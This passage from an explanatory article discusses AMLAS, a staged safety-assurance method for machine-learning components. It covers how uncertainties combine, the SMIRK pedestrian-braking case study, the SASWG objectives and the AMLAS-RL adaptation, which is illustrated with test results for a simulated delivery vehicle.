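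Another objection is that ML developers don't work in orderly stages. They train a model, see what goes wrong, change the data and train again. AMLAS allows for this repetition, so its stages are better understood as kinds of work than as periods in a schedule. There is still a practical risk that a safety case could combine a data argument about the newest pictures with test results for a model trained on the old ones. AMLAS's letters identify types of artefact, so the team also needs version numbers to show that all parts of the safety case describe the same model.

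### Whether the uncertainties combine

Suppose engineers could be 95% sure of each of the six arguments, and the safety case needed all six to be right. The chance that all six were right would be between 70% and 95%, depending on how the arguments are related. It would be about 74% (0.95⁶) if they were independent, but they are not, since a mistake about the operating environment could undermine several at once.

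Even this calculation is too simple for AMLAS, because strong verification results can partly make up for weak evidence about training. Burton and Herd note that separate confidence arguments, of the kind York introduced in 2011, do not give a number for confidence in the argument as a whole. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate one, including Bayesian methods. These methods need reliable confidence values for the individual parts, which people often have to supply by judgement.

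Burton and Herd instead distinguish four levels of uncertainty, using a scheme from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the night example, the levels are roughly as follows:

1. Chance: the detector's results vary from one picture to another.
2. Statistical confidence: with 280 successes in 400 attempts, the true rate for pictures of this kind is probably between 65% and 75%.
3. Completeness of the evidence: the 400 pictures may not represent the nights on which people will use the car.
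4. Knowledge of the situation: there may be important kinds of darkness that nobody on the team has thought of.

More pictures of the same kind narrow the range at level 2 but do little about levels 3 and 4. Burton and Herd also distinguish a measured failure rate, which counts every test sample equally, from the rate in operation, which depends on how often each situation occurs. In the example, 10% of the pedestrians appear at night. If the share in operation were 30%, the detector would find about 89% of all pedestrians (0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 70%), not 94.3%.

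These problems affect an undivided argument just as much. Dividing the argument can help engineers see where each uncertainty enters, but it cannot replace judgement about unknown conditions with statistics. Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if either the environment and task or the system's behaviour is well understood. They do not think current methods can produce such an argument when all of these are highly uncertain.

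### The stages in use: SMIRK

The fullest public test of the stage structure is its use on SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS while developing the system's ML component. They believed theirs was the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its creators.

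The project shows that an outside team can complete the stages and combine the results. Borg and colleagues worked with all 34 artefacts and published the complete safety argument in an appendix. They cover the system's requirements, data, model and testing in turn, and describe development and assurance as intertwined.

The SMIRK safety case also shows how much work the method takes. It is large even though SMIRK operates under a deliberately minimal set of conditions. A car for ordinary roads would need far more evidence, and its engineers would have to keep that evidence consistent each time they repeated a stage.

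Developers select a model using a fitness function, a formula that combines several measures into one score. Borg and colleagues found that this formula contains essential trade-offs, so the whole project team has to agree on it. A developer who gives too little weight to missed pedestrians during model learning (stage 4) could undo a careful decision made when setting requirements (stage 2). But the SMIRK team did not build a second safety case without stages for comparison, so their work cannot show whether staging made the argument better.

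### Objectives without a lifecycle

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG) instead produced a set of objectives that leave the order of work and the form of the argument to the user. The first release, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), came out two years before AMLAS. It listed a small set of objectives that any compelling safety argument for an autonomous system should meet. The group had developed them from theory, and nobody had yet tried them in practice.

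SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) states that its guidance does not depend on a particular development approach, lifecycle or argument structure. A draft leaflet from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) describes 45 objectives in three frameworks, each with a discussion of what it contributes.

This makes the objectives easier to fit to an unusual project. A company can keep its own development process, and engineers can arrange their argument by hazard. But the wording also has to be general. The working group sometimes uses terms such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and expects users to explain and justify how they interpret them. The team therefore has to decide what evidence would be suitable, when to collect it and where it belongs in the argument. AMLAS specifies more of the timing and structure in advance, though its users also have to justify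 how much evidence is enough.

The York team knew of this alternative, and Hawkins and colleagues list an edition of the objectives among the documents to use alongside AMLAS. Rob Ashmore, whose lifecycle survey provided the initial basis for AMLAS, also wrote the 2020 edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Asgari and colleagues, 2020), with 17 others. A team could use both approaches by building its argument in stages and then checking it against the objectives for omissions.

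### What changed for reinforcement learning

AMLAS-RL, the 2025 adaptation for reinforcement learning, tests how far the stages depend on supervised learning. Hawkins, Burton and three other researchers developed it, keeping all six stages and leaving the first unchanged.

In stage 2, the requirements on the model overlap more with those on the whole system. A program that drives a vehicle makes a series of decisions, and whether one of them is safe often depends on what follows. How much the requirements overlap depends on how much of the vehicle the program controls.

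Stage 3 changed the most. A reinforcement learning program generates its data as it acts, so instead of three data sets the team produces three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The four properties of data still apply, but in a new form. If the program learns in a simulator, for example, accuracy means the simulator reproduces the real dynamics, and balance means the training plan encourages the program to explore and to revisit situations where necessary.

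Stage 4 is much the same, except that the development log must include the reward function. In stage 5, the verification team has to check more than the reward, because a program can earn a high reward through undesirable behaviour. In stage 6, the erroneous behaviour log has to cover sequences of states, since a dangerous manoeuvre may consist of steps that look harmless on their own.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* applies the stages to a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The verification team ran 500 ordinary trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle:

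| Measure | Ordinary trials | Trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.51 steps | 23.48 steps |
| Missions with a collision | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the ordinary trials but failed two of its requirements in a deliberately difficult test that started it near the obstacle. The researchers recommend returning to stage 3 to reconsider all three plans. The stages should expose weaknesses in this way.

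The example also shows how an error can pass between stages. The safety requirement limits a mission to 20 steps, but the tests report an average. An average of 15.51 is compatible with many missions taking well over 20 steps, so even the ordinary trials do not show that the vehicle met this requirement. In stage 2, the researchers decided that the requirement needed no further translation, and the test plan then compared averages with it. The success rates are also less conclusive than they look. With only 250 trials, a vehicle whose true rate is above 60% could easily score 57.6%, and 500 trials are too few to confirm that a vehicle scoring 60.8% meets the 60% limit.

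The overlap that the reward function creates between stages 3 and 4 remains unresolved. The researchers plan to investigate it with a physical robot, which will learn a task in simulation and then have to perform it in the real world.
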